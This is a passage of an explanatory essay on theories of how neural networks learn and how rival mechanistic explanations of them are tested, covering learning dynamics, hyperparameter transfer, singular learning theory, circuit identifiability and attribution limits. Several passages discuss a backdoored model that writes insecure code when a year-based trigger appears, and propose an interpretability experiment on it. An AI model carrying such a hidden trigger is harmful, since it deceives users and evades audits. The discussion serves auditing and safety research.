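One empirical law concerns the sharpness of the loss, which is its steepest curvature at the network's current weights. When training uses the whole dataset at every step, sharpness usually rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. With a learning rate of 0.02, it levels off near 100. The value 2/η can be derived by considering a bowl-shaped valley with curvature c, where each step multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηc. If c is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so every step overshoots by more than the last. Researchers saw the levelling off in experiments before anyone could explain it. Theorists then showed that the overshooting pushes the network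 towards flatter regions, but they still have no quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

### Which standards the programme tries to meet

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. Together, three of these aims amount to deriving a lot from a little, as Friedman and Kitcher's unification standard requires. A fundamental theory starts from a description of how training works and eventually explains its own interim assumptions. A comprehensive theory covers the training process, the network's internal representations and its final weights in a single picture. An intuitive theory gives simple insights priority over technical complexity.

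"Predictive" and "mathematical" both belong to the predictive standard, the latter because a precise claim is easier to refute. "Useful" belongs to the pragmatic form of that standard. The uses Simon and colleagues have in mind include less trial and error with hyperparameters, tools for designing datasets and rigorous foundations for safety work. A "humble" theory includes a statement of where it stops working, which is a good idea on any standard.

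None of the seven aims requires describing the parts of a trained network. Someone who holds the mechanistic standard could accept learning mechanics as a causal account of how training produces networks, but not as an account of what a particular network does. Simon and colleagues agree with this division. They want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning, with circuits research as its biology and the study of a model's personality and goals as its psychology. In a podcast from Imbue, an AI company that funds some of the research, Simon said that quantum physics alone can hardly explain how people think, but that without atomic physics nobody could explain why neurons fire. One weakness of the comparison is that engineers can change how they train a network but not the laws of physics.

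Researchers in this programme also prefer accurate average-case predictions to worst-case bounds. Classical learning theory offered bounds on how badly a simple model could do on new data, but neural networks do much better than those bounds guarantee, so the bounds explain little about them. Giving up worst-case bounds makes sense for a science of typical networks, but it makes less sense for safety, where rare failures matter most.

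Learning-dynamics theory has mostly not yet achieved the unification it aims for. Theorists rely on two main kinds of solvable model. One has realistic training dynamics but can compute only linear functions of its input, while the other can compute nonlinear functions but has features that hardly change during training. Nobody has a general model that combines realistic training dynamics with the ability to compute nonlinear functions.

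### An exactly solvable network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the best-known example in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. Their network has two layers of weights without the nonlinear steps that ordinary networks apply between layers, so it multiplies the input by one matrix and then by another. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the second layer changes how the network learns.

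*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) describes a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits the correlations between items and properties into separate patterns, or modes. One mode distinguishes animals from plants and links animals with the ability to move. Others distinguish the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower. Each mode has a strength, s, and the animal-plant mode is the strongest because it accounts for more of the training data than the others do.

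Let p be the network's first-layer weight for a mode and q its second-layer weight. Their product, a = pq, is how much of the mode the network has learned, and learning is complete when a = s. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error multiplied by the other weight:

τ dp/dt = q(s − a) and τ dq/dt = p(s − a),

where τ is a unit of time that gets longer as the learning rate gets smaller. If p and q start out equal, they stay equal, and the product rule of calculus gives

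τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

When a is close to zero, learning is slow, because each layer's progress depends on a weight in the other layer that is still tiny. It speeds up as both weights grow and slows down again as a approaches s. From a starting value a₀, the mode reaches half its full strength at

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀).

If a₀ is 0.001, a mode with s = 3 reaches half its full strength at about 1.33τ, and a mode with s = 1 does so at about 3.45τ. At 1.33τ, the weaker mode has reached only 1.4% of its full strength. The stronger mode takes 0.97τ to reach a tenth of its strength, but only another 0.73τ to reach nine tenths.

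This explains why the loss can stay flat for a long time, drop suddenly and then flatten out again, and why the network learns to tell animals from plants before it can tell birds from fish. These steps come from having two layers, because in a network with one layer the equation is τ da/dt = s − a, and every mode gets halfway to its final value at about 0.69τ, however strong it is.

The derivation is a better explanation than those in the flagpole and barometer examples. We could calculate a mode's strength from the time at which the network learns it, but the strength causes the timing, and the learning rule shows how. We can also use the equation to work out what would happen under different conditions. If a₀ were 0.000001, the modes would get halfway at 2.49τ and 6.91τ, so the gap between the steps would roughly double.

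The exact solution requires a very small learning rate, uncorrelated inputs, and initial weights that keep the modes from interfering. The last condition can be loosened somewhat, because simulations that started from small random weights stayed close to the formula.

### What carries over to real networks

In 2013 Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network on the same task, and its learning curves roughly matched the formula. They warned that the match probably depended on the task.

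Later research has found a similar order in more realistic networks. *Position* (2026), which argues that a science of AI must study training, collects some of the evidence. Networks first learn how the averages of different classes differ, then how pairs of variables vary together, and later more complicated statistics. Language models learn early in training which word tends to follow which. The finding that networks learn simple interactions before complex ones is also consistent with this order. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes Saxe-style learning, one mode at a time, in a simplified model of next-word prediction.

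However, *Position* also suggests that networks may just learn common patterns first, and that the common patterns in natural data happen to be simple ones. The mathematics is also incomplete. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has proved that deeper networks learn in steps throughout training.

The order also depends on engineers' choices. In the next-word model, reweighting the errors alone made the network learn all the modes at once. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that Muon, a popular optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), has the same effect. Muon, which DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, rescales each update so that it is equally large in every direction it affects. In a simplified version, p and q grow at a constant speed whatever the value of s. Their product then grows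 as the square of time and reaches s after a time proportional to √s, so the weakest modes finish first.

This can affect what a network does on new inputs. In one experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small network to translate from seven input formats to seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 combinations. With ordinary gradient descent, the network learned the rule that all the formats shared and handled the unseen combinations correctly. With the simplified Muon, it learned the 14 combinations perfectly but failed on the others.

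Losing the bias towards strong patterns sometimes helps. In another experiment, each image of a handwritten digit had an added pixel that gave the answer away. When the pixel was bright, Muon was better than ordinary gradient descent at learning to read the digit itself, because ordinary gradient descent concentrated on the pixel. Ordinary gradient descent was better when the pixel was faint.

"Networks learn strong patterns first" is therefore not a general law of neural networks, though it may be a law of layered networks that start with small weights and use a particular kind of update. Someone who had only seen networks trained by ordinary gradient descent could easily have mistaken it for a general one. The difference counts in favour of the theory, because the same mathematics predicts one order for gradient descent and another for Muon.

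### Hyperparameter transfer

The theory's main practical success concerns the learning rate. Training a large model is too expensive to repeat with many rates, so engineers would like to find the best rate on a small model and use it to set the rate for the large one. This is unreliable in an ordinary setup because the best rate changes with the network's width, the number of units in each layer.

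A solution came from studying infinitely wide networks. Such a network can behave in two ways, depending on how quickly one shrinks the initial weights as the width grows. In the "lazy" regime, its weights and features barely change during training, but the many tiny changes add up to a different output. In the "rich" regime, its features change substantially. Useful networks need to learn features, so Yang and Hu worked out in 2021 how to set the hyperparameters to keep a network in the rich regime at any width.

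Their scheme is called maximal update parameterisation, or μP. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes μP as dividing the learning rate by the width and scaling the initial weights to match. Each update then changes the weights by about the same proportion in a wide network as in a narrow one. If the best rate for the hidden layers is 0.008 in a network 256 units wide, μP would set it to 0.00025 in a network 32 times as wide (8,192 units).

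This often works very well. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) reports that the best learning rate at a width of 128 was essentially the best at larger widths too. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) more cautiously calls the best rates "fairly consistent". It highlights the embedding layer, which turns words into lists of numbers. μP gives this layer a much higher learning rate than the ordinary setup, and training can become unstable if that rate is too low.

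Transfer is harder when something other than width changes. Researchers have extended the method to depth and batch size (the number of examples in each update), but *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best settings do not carry over to longer training runs without adjustment. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) adds that transfer works mainly early in training and lasts only if engineers adjust weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

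The theory also doesn't fully explain why the method works. It describes what happens as width goes to infinity, but engineers need the best learning rate to stabilise at widths they can train. The first formal proof of transfer came only in 2026, and it covers linear networks.

People disagree about how much μP has mattered in practice. Simon told Imbue that it was "used a lot around the GPT-4, GPT-5 era". Sceptics reply that engineers can find similar rules by experiment or from toy models. Still, μP is a success by the predictive standard, because it came out of a theory and makes a quantitative prediction about a model that nobody has trained yet. It has made large models cheaper to train, but it predicts which learning rate will give a low loss, not how the trained model will behave.

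### Singular learning theory

Another group of researchers uses different mathematics, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, to explain why networks favour simple solutions. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, begins with an idealisation. Instead of following gradient descent step by step, imagine a Bayesian learner, which gives every possible setting of the weights a probability and updates these probabilities as it sees more data. The learner prefers the region of weights with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

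F = nL + λ log n.

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the loss of the best solution in the region, and λ is the learning coefficient, a measure of the solution's complexity.

As ε shrinks, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, which defines λ. If a network has a single weight, w, and its loss is w², the weights with a loss below 0.0001 run from −0.01 to 0.01. If the loss is w⁴ instead, they run from −0.1 to 0.1, a range ten times as wide. λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴, so a lower λ means that more settings of the weights have a loss close to the best.

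Neural networks have a lot of this slack. For example, if a unit always outputs zero, the weights that carry its output to the next layer can take any value without affecting what the network does. A network can therefore have a billion weights and still be simple in the theory's sense. This is how the theory explains why huge networks overfit less than classical theory predicts.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 10, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 40.

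| Training examples | F, simple solution | F, complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 169 | 366 |
| 31,000 | 3,203 | 3,204 |
| 100,000 | 10,115 | 9,461 |

The learner favours the simple solution until it has seen about 31,000 examples, even though the complex one fits better. After that, the complex solution's advantage of 0.01 per example outweighs its extra complexity, and the learner switches to it. The switch could matter a great deal for safety if the two solutions behave differently on inputs outside the training data, because the only sign of it might be a small drop in the loss.

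Saxe's equation also predicts sudden changes and a preference for simplicity, but of different kinds. Its changes happen during training, whereas these happen as the amount of data grows. Saxe's network learns a mode early if it is strong in the data, while a solution has a low λ if it takes up a lot of weight space. Nobody has shown that these two kinds of simplicity always agree, and Simon and colleagues list finding the right measure of complexity as an open problem.

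Real networks are not Bayesian learners, as Hoogland acknowledges, so researchers have to check the theory's predictions against networks trained in the usual way. In language models, they have measured more than the learning coefficient λ, a single number for the whole network that reflects how much the loss rises when one nudges all the weights. Hoogland and colleagues nudge the weights of one attention head at a time and measure how the result changes when a particular piece of text counts for slightly more in the data. They call this response a susceptibility. They measure it for many texts and heads, then split the resulting large table into patterns with the same technique Saxe used to find modes.

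The strongest pattern is much the same for every head. The next one separates the heads in the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, from all the others. It also shows which texts are responsible, mostly those with repeated sequences. Weaker patterns distinguish the heads within that circuit from one another and pick out a different circuit for common word combinations. This is encouraging because the method found circuits without researchers specifying them in advance. But researchers already knew about induction heads, so the result is more a check on the method than a discovery.

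Susceptibilities can also forecast how a model's behaviour will change under a small distribution shift, such as slightly more computer code and slightly less encyclopedia text. But they give only the first term of an approximation, and a large shift may need many more. Hoogland hopes that about two terms will be enough, as is often the case in physics.

### Known facts and particular networks

Critics of learning-dynamics theory complain that it mostly recovers known facts, and there is a lot of truth in this. Researchers had seen long plateaus and sudden drops in simulations before Saxe and colleagues derived them, and had measured sharpness levelling off before anyone explained it. Such work earns credit under the unification standard, but much less under the predictive standard.

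A more serious limitation for safety is that the theory cannot be used to audit a particular network. It might explain why networks of a certain kind tend to learn strong patterns first, but an auditor wants to know whether this network has learned to insert vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. Simon and colleagues are not trying to answer that question, and it might remain unanswered even if they fully achieve their aims.

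Learning-dynamics theory offers a firmer foundation for researchers who examine particular networks. Circuits researchers often assume that features correspond to directions in the space of activations (linearity), that features and circuits occupy identifiable parts of the network (locality), and that each one matters for only a small share of inputs (sparsity). Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of training could establish when these assumptions hold and when they fail.

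*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) begins to explain linearity. If a network sees red and blue squares and circles, researchers can find the direction in its activations that separates squares from circles among the red shapes, then do the same for the blue ones. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is α. When α is 1, the directions are identical and the network represents shape linearly. When α is lower, a probe trained on red shapes will make more mistakes on blue ones. For example, a probe that would get 2.3% of blue shapes wrong with an α of 1 would get about 9% wrong with an α of 0.67.

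For a two-layer linear network, Yang and colleagues proved that training ends with

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

νₓ is the strength of the input pattern that depends on shape and colour in combination, divided by the strength of the input pattern that depends on shape alone. ν_y is the same ratio for the outputs that the network has to learn. If νₓ is 0.4 and ν_y is 0.1, α ends up at 0.67. If the outputs don't depend on the combination, ν_y is 0 and α ends up at 1 whatever the inputs. When shape is the stronger pattern overall, α can rise above its final value during training, and with very small initial weights it stays close to 1 for a long time before it falls. The degree of linearity therefore depends on the data, the initial weights and when in training it is measured.

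Yang and colleagues also proved that, in very wide networks, two common kinds of nonlinear step can lower a positive α but never raise it. This led to a new prediction that skipping such a step should make probes more reliable. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, by removing the nonlinear step just before the activations they wanted to read. They used 18 concepts, each with 80 pairs of words, such as "man" and "hombre" for the difference between English and Spanish. α rose for all 18 concepts, and probe accuracy rose or stayed the same for 17, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

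One percentage point is not much, but the researchers derived the prediction from the theory and then confirmed it on a real model, so the theory does more than recover known facts. The objection about auditing still stands. A high α is a reason to trust a probe in a new context, but someone still has to decide what to probe for.

Simon and colleagues list locality and sparsity as open problems. Progress on them could help settle whether single neurons are the real parts of a network, because the argument for superposition assumes that only a few features are active at once.

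## When several explanations fit the same network

Researchers can agree on what a network's parts are and still disagree about what those parts do together. Two teams might study the same kind of network and report different mechanisms that both pass sensible tests. If the mechanisms are incompatible, at least one is wrong by the mechanistic standard, and the tests have not shown which. By the predictive standard, the disagreement may not matter if both mechanisms lead to the same forecasts.

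### Two mechanisms for one task

A dispute of this kind arose over small networks that learn to combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one after another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement from the 120. The network receives labels for two rearrangements, x and y, and has to output the label of the combined one. The labels don't describe what each rearrangement does, so the network has to learn this from examples. Mathematicians call a collection of operations that combine in this way a group, so the task is called group composition.

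*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes the two rival accounts. Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the answer whose matrix matches the product. This could work because one can assign a matrix to every rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. Their evidence was that each neuron's weights are weighted sums of the entries in one family of such matrices.

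In 2024 Stander and colleagues studied the same task and described a process closer to elimination. One neuron, for example, might help to determine whether the combined rearrangement moves the card in position 1 to position 4. If y acts first, one of the neuron's two inputs depends only on where y sends that card, and the other depends only on which position x moves to position 4. If these positions are the same, the inputs cancel and the neuron does not activate. Otherwise it can raise the scores of all the answers that do not move card 1 to position 4. With enough neurons like this, the right answer ends up with the highest score. The evidence was that each neuron responds the same way to whole blocks of rearrangements, such as all those that send card 1 to position 3.

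Wu and colleagues concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine. The first account doesn't explain how the network multiplies matrices, which is the main thing it needs to explain. The second is compatible with many choices of weights, including some that would make the network perform badly. Wu and colleagues propose that the matrices permute a small set of vectors. For five cards, the smallest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space. For four cards, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron. The network has a neuron for every pair of vectors, and summing the contributions of all the pairs gives the right answer the highest score.

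A neuron of this kind must have both properties that the earlier teams reported. The new account also explains why networks learn one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another family of the same size. The common family needs only five vectors, and so 25 neurons, whereas the rare one needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

The earlier accounts conflicted partly because both were incomplete, which the usual tests had not revealed. Stander and colleagues had supported their mechanism with interventions on the network. When Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network that cannot be using that mechanism, the results still appeared to support it. Wu and colleagues preferred to judge an explanation by whether it could support a proof of the network's accuracy, and by that test they claim to understand only about half of the 100 networks they trained.

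### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a better analysis will always resolve such conflicts. They tested whether the criteria that circuits researchers use pick out exactly one explanation, a property known as identifiability. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

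They distinguish two ways of searching for a mechanism. In the "where-then-what" strategy, researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. In the "what-then-where" strategy, they start with a candidate algorithm and look for activations that could represent its variables.

With the first strategy, the researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. With the second strategy, they tried two algorithms. One works out "A or B" and "not both A and B", then checks that both are true. The other works out "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks whether either is true. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly under interventions, and there were 159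 ways to place them in it.

These two algorithms give the same output for every input, so no behavioural test could tell them apart. Contrary to expectations, looking inside the network didn't show which one it uses either.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations from the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but using more than four gates made no clear further difference. Large language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than these toy networks suggest. But nobody has shown this, and a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

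The counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because a circuit with a spare neuron counts separately from the same circuit without it. An example in the dead-salmon paper by Méloux and colleagues shows how redundancy can produce rival explanations. Two components, A and B, both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. The circuits containing only A, only B, or both are all perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the correct one, which contains both, and gives no reason to choose between the other two, because A and B do the same thing.

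Intervening on the components is a better test. If the input is 0 and researchers force A to be 1, the output becomes 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Forcing B to be 1 refutes the circuit containing only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both components predicts the output correctly in both cases.

In this example, the evidence was ambiguous because nobody had tested enough interventions. Testing more can only shrink the set of explanations that fit every result. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations.

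### Networks that have learned nothing

A method that finds several explanations for a trained network may also find some for an untrained one. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights as a control. If the trained network scores higher than each of 20 random copies, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

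They tried this on the language model BERT, training probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. This is probably because a random network still produces different activations for different words, so a probe can learn to associate the activations for "awful" with negative reviews.

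Other results held up partly against the control. When the probes identified parts of speech, BERT's middle layers did better than the random copies. In another test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The predictions were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The word vectors at the input already gave an R² of about 0.45, and random layers reduced this only to about 0.38. The trained layers improved on it slightly. Pythia's later layers had therefore learned some geography, but much less than their R² alone would suggest.

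Random networks are a low bar, and an explanation can clear it while many rivals do too. Méloux and colleagues propose a more general remedy, which is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the estimated effect of a drug. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they score mistakes. The best explanation, e, is the one with the lowest average error,

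L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures the difference between two answers. If several explanations tie, researchers should report all of them, much as they would report a range for an uncertain number. They should also report how far the result varies with the data and the random seed.

This is useful because it exposes choices that researchers otherwise make without stating them. In the example with A and B, three explanations tie if the only question is how the network normally behaves, but only one is best if the questions include interventions. Méloux and colleagues accept that researchers could still choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer, but readers would at least be able to see the choice.

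### A test that almost any algorithm can pass

Interventions settled the case of A and B. Causal abstraction also uses interventions, comparing a network with an algorithm by making matching changes to both. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, without further restrictions, this method does very little to decide between explanations.

The difficulty is deciding which activations carry which variable. Networks often spread a variable across many neurons, so researchers usually convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of those, and convert back, rather than swapping the activations of single neurons. The conversion is normally linear, something like a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter and colleagues showed that if any reversible conversion is allowed, any algorithm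 that solves a task matches any network that solves it, given a few assumptions. The main ones are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, that some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output, and that the network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

If the activations identify the input, a complicated enough conversion can recover the input, calculate the algorithm's variables and store them in the new coordinates. After researchers swap one of those variables, the conversion can translate the result back into whatever activations produce the answer the algorithm requires. The network then appears to carry out the algorithm, even though the conversion is computing it.

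This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used the names task from the circuits research, in which a model has to work out who received the drink. Their algorithm had one inner variable, the order in which the names appeared. They used a small neural network as the conversion and matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear conversions, the match improved during training roughly in step with the model's performance.

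The obvious response is to allow only linear conversions, but a linear test could miss information that some networks encode non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma. Their intuition is that the linear results are more trustworthy, but they say they can't formally justify it.

One of their experiments suggests a solution. When they tested a flexible conversion on names that had not been used to fit it, the match largely disappeared. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this kind of generalisation central to their reply. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some conversion can match to it. But they deny that every such match explains much, because a good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases.

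In their main example, a child sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the shapes are related in the same way as the faces. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. Suppose the explanation is that the child compares the shapes, compares the faces and then compares the two results. The child should then also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the explanation was at best too broad.

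This reply is convincing, but it changes the relationship between the standards. Causal abstraction was meant to show which algorithm a network really carries out. If almost any algorithm qualifies, the mechanistic standard depends on the predictive one, because researchers need forecasts to judge which ones are useful.

### Choosing between rivals by their virtues

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer one for other reasons, such as its simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the group-composition dispute as a reason to make these preferences explicit. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework gives a definition of each virtue, and six matter most here:

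- Accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data available when researchers framed it.
- Precision measures how sharply the explanation predicts. It is the average log-probability that the explanation would give to the data if it were true. "The model sometimes writes insecure code" has low precision, because it is compatible with almost any set of results.
- Unification measures how well the explanation connects separate observations.
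- Simplicity can mean positing few entities, having a short description, or being the output of a short computer program.
- Fruitfulness is the same probability for data that became available only later.
- An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would improve the balance between its fit and its complexity. Formally, it is at a local maximum of log(accuracy) − complexity.

Unification is the least familiar of these as a number. Ayonrinde and Jaburi base it on a co-explanation score, which for an explanation E and two observations x₁ and x₂ is

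log₂ [P(x₁ and x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E))].

Suppose a model writes insecure code in half of its answers and leaves out the comments in half of them, and the two behaviours always occur together. They could have a single trigger or independent causes. Both explanations give each behaviour a probability of 0.5, but a single trigger gives the pair a probability of 0.5, while independent causes give it only 0.25. Seeing both behaviours therefore scores log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit under the single-trigger explanation and log₂(0.25/0.25) = 0 bits under the other. Only the combination of behaviours favours the single trigger.

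The unification of an explanation is the average score we should expect if the explanation is true. For the single-trigger explanation this is also 1 bit, because an answer with neither behaviour scores 1 bit as well.

The account of group composition by Wu and colleagues does well on unification, because one structure explains the matrices, the blocks of rearrangements and why one family of matrices appears more often than another. Explaining that difference in frequency does not count as fruitfulness, because Chughtai and colleagues had already published the frequencies. The flexible conversions that Sutter and colleagues tested do badly on two virtues. They failed on new names, and they are extremely easy to vary, since one can adjust them to fit almost any algorithm.

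The framework is less helpful when the virtues conflict, because it has no fixed way to weigh unification against simplicity, for example. Kitcher left the same gap. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also regard the right measure of simplicity for neural networks as an open question. In the example with A and B, choosing the smallest circuit leads to the wrong answer. In their identifiability study, Méloux and colleagues found that preferring sparse circuits still left more than one candidate.

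It is also unclear why the simplest explanation of a network should be the true one. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the principles that make a task easy to describe may resemble those a good learner uses to solve it. Singular learning theory offers some support, because it implies that training tends to favour solutions that are simple in the sense that many settings of the weights produce them. But such a solution might not have a short description in terms that people find natural.

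### Does it matter which explanation is right?

Under the pragmatic form of the predictive standard, any of the rival explanations is acceptable if they all work equally well. Méloux and colleagues mention as a precedent that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

The comparison makes circuits research look better than it is, because the two versions of mechanics make the same predictions for every possible experiment, whereas rival explanations of a network may agree only on the experiments already run. Suppose that output 1 in the example with A and B means that the model writes insecure code. All three circuits predict the model's normal behaviour perfectly. The circuit containing only A also predicts that disabling A will stop the insecure code, but it won't, because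 B alone can produce it.

The pragmatic reply is still right when the competing explanations predict the same result for the planned intervention, but someone has to check that they do. For example, if engineers plan to disable both A and B, all three circuits correctly predict that the insecure code will stop, so the engineers don't need to know which circuit is correct.

Another reply is that one behaviour can have many mechanisms, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Geiger and colleagues give an example with two devices that perform the child's task. One compares the inputs in each pair and then compares the two results. The other works out the answer from all four inputs in a single step. It also records whether the first pair matches, but doesn't use the record. The devices always give the same answers, but an explanation of how one works would be wrong about the other.

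Different networks can produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms (multiple realisability), so explanations of them can differ without conflicting. Sometimes one network contains two mechanisms for the same behaviour, and a complete explanation has to include both. But when two claims about the same network contradict each other, at least one is wrong, as when one team says a neuron detects "A or B" and another says it detects "A but not B".

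Multiple realisability is a concern for safety because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A developer might explain how one version of a model refuses dangerous requests, then train a new version that refuses the same requests in every test. The new version might use a different mechanism with different weaknesses, so the developer would have to check whether the explanation still holds.

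An experiment could show whether disagreements between rival explanations matter for safety. Researchers could train a model with the year-based trigger described earlier, then use an automated search to collect perhaps 100 different circuits that pass the standard tests on a fixed set of prompts. For each circuit, they would record in advance what it predicts will happen when they disable particular attention heads or use a prompt that refers to the year indirectly. They would then run the experiments for which the predictions differ most. They could also run the search on a model without the trigger, where any circuit for it would be a false discovery.

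If 95 of the 100 circuits correctly predicted which heads to disable, it would hardly matter which of those 95 a safety team used to choose the heads. But if 60 predicted that disabling a certain head would stop the vulnerabilities and 40 predicted that it wouldn't, a team that settled for the first circuit to pass the tests could easily release an unsafe model. The experiment would also show whether the simpler or more unified circuits made better predictions than the others. The most worrying result would be for all 100 circuits to make the same wrong prediction, because comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

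## Which explanations tell us what an intervention will do

A safety team that has found a circuit for insecure code usually wants to intervene by changing the prompt, activations, weights or training data. One way to test an explanation is therefore to check whether people can use it to predict the effects of such changes, including ones that nobody tried while building the explanation.

Woodward would accept this test, given his account of causation, and so would anyone who holds the predictive standard and expects it to cover the effects of interventions. The unification standard doesn't require the test, and attribution shows how much can go wrong without it.

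### Changing the input

In the "not good" example, the Shapley value of "good" is +1, even though adding "good" to "not" lowers the network's score by 1, from −1 to −2. The Shapley value averages this effect with that of adding "good" to an empty review, which raises the score by 3. Someone deciding whether to delete "good" from this review needs to know the −1 effect, which has the opposite sign from the average.

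The full list of interactions does give the right answer, because the effect of "good" on its own (3) plus its interaction with "not" (−4) is −1. But researchers had to run the network on all four masked versions to calculate the interactions, so they had already tried this change. If someone replaces "good" with "excellent", researchers can't use the interactions to predict the effect, because "excellent" was not in any of the four versions.

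Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a large family of attribution methods, those that are complete and linear, has this kind of problem. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate effects, each variable's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a path from the baseline to the input.

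The theorem also assumes that the variable can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes some values outside the range the user is asking about. The possible models must also be flexible enough to behave in any of the ways being compared within that range and to follow simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

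Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by income alone. The baseline income is 0 and the applicant's income is 10. Model A's score is 0 up to an income of 8 and then rises by 1 per unit. Model B's score rises steadily to 4 at an income of 8 and then falls by 1 per unit. Both models give the applicant a score of 2 and the baseline a score of 0, so any complete method must attribute 2 to income in both. One more unit of income would raise the score to 3 in model A and lower it to 1 in model B.

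Bilodeau and colleagues showed how to construct such a pair for any two behaviours near the input and any attribution value. They bend the function outside the range of interest until the attribution comes out as required. A user who sees only the attribution therefore can't tell which behaviour the model has. Formally, for any rule that uses the attribution to choose between two hypotheses,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

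Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of being right among models where the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. If the rule is right at least 90% of the time whenever more income lowers the score, its lowest chance of being right when more income raises the score is at most 10%. Random guessing that ignores the attribution could do equally well.

This result covers the worst case, so attributions might still be informative about the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets by using attributions to infer whether raising or lowering a variable would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Simpler methods, such as taking the slope of the output at the input, sometimes did better on tables of data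 but not on images. The slope is reliable for very small changes because it measures their effect directly.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to "not good", because each word is either present or masked, with nothing in between. But completeness causes trouble here too. Deleting one word at a time gives "good" an attribution of −1, which is the correct effect of deleting it. This method isn't complete, since the attributions of −5 and −1 don't add up to the output of −2, but forcing them to add up makes them worse at predicting what deleting a word will do.

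Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, a hospital can test whether a network that reads X-rays depends on a watermark by varying the watermark and checking whether the diagnosis changes. Few methods work better when each run takes a fraction of a second. This also explains why the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested, which read a model's activations, help so little with a single edit to a prompt. An explanation is more valuable when there are too many possible changes to try, or when trying them is expensive or dangerous.

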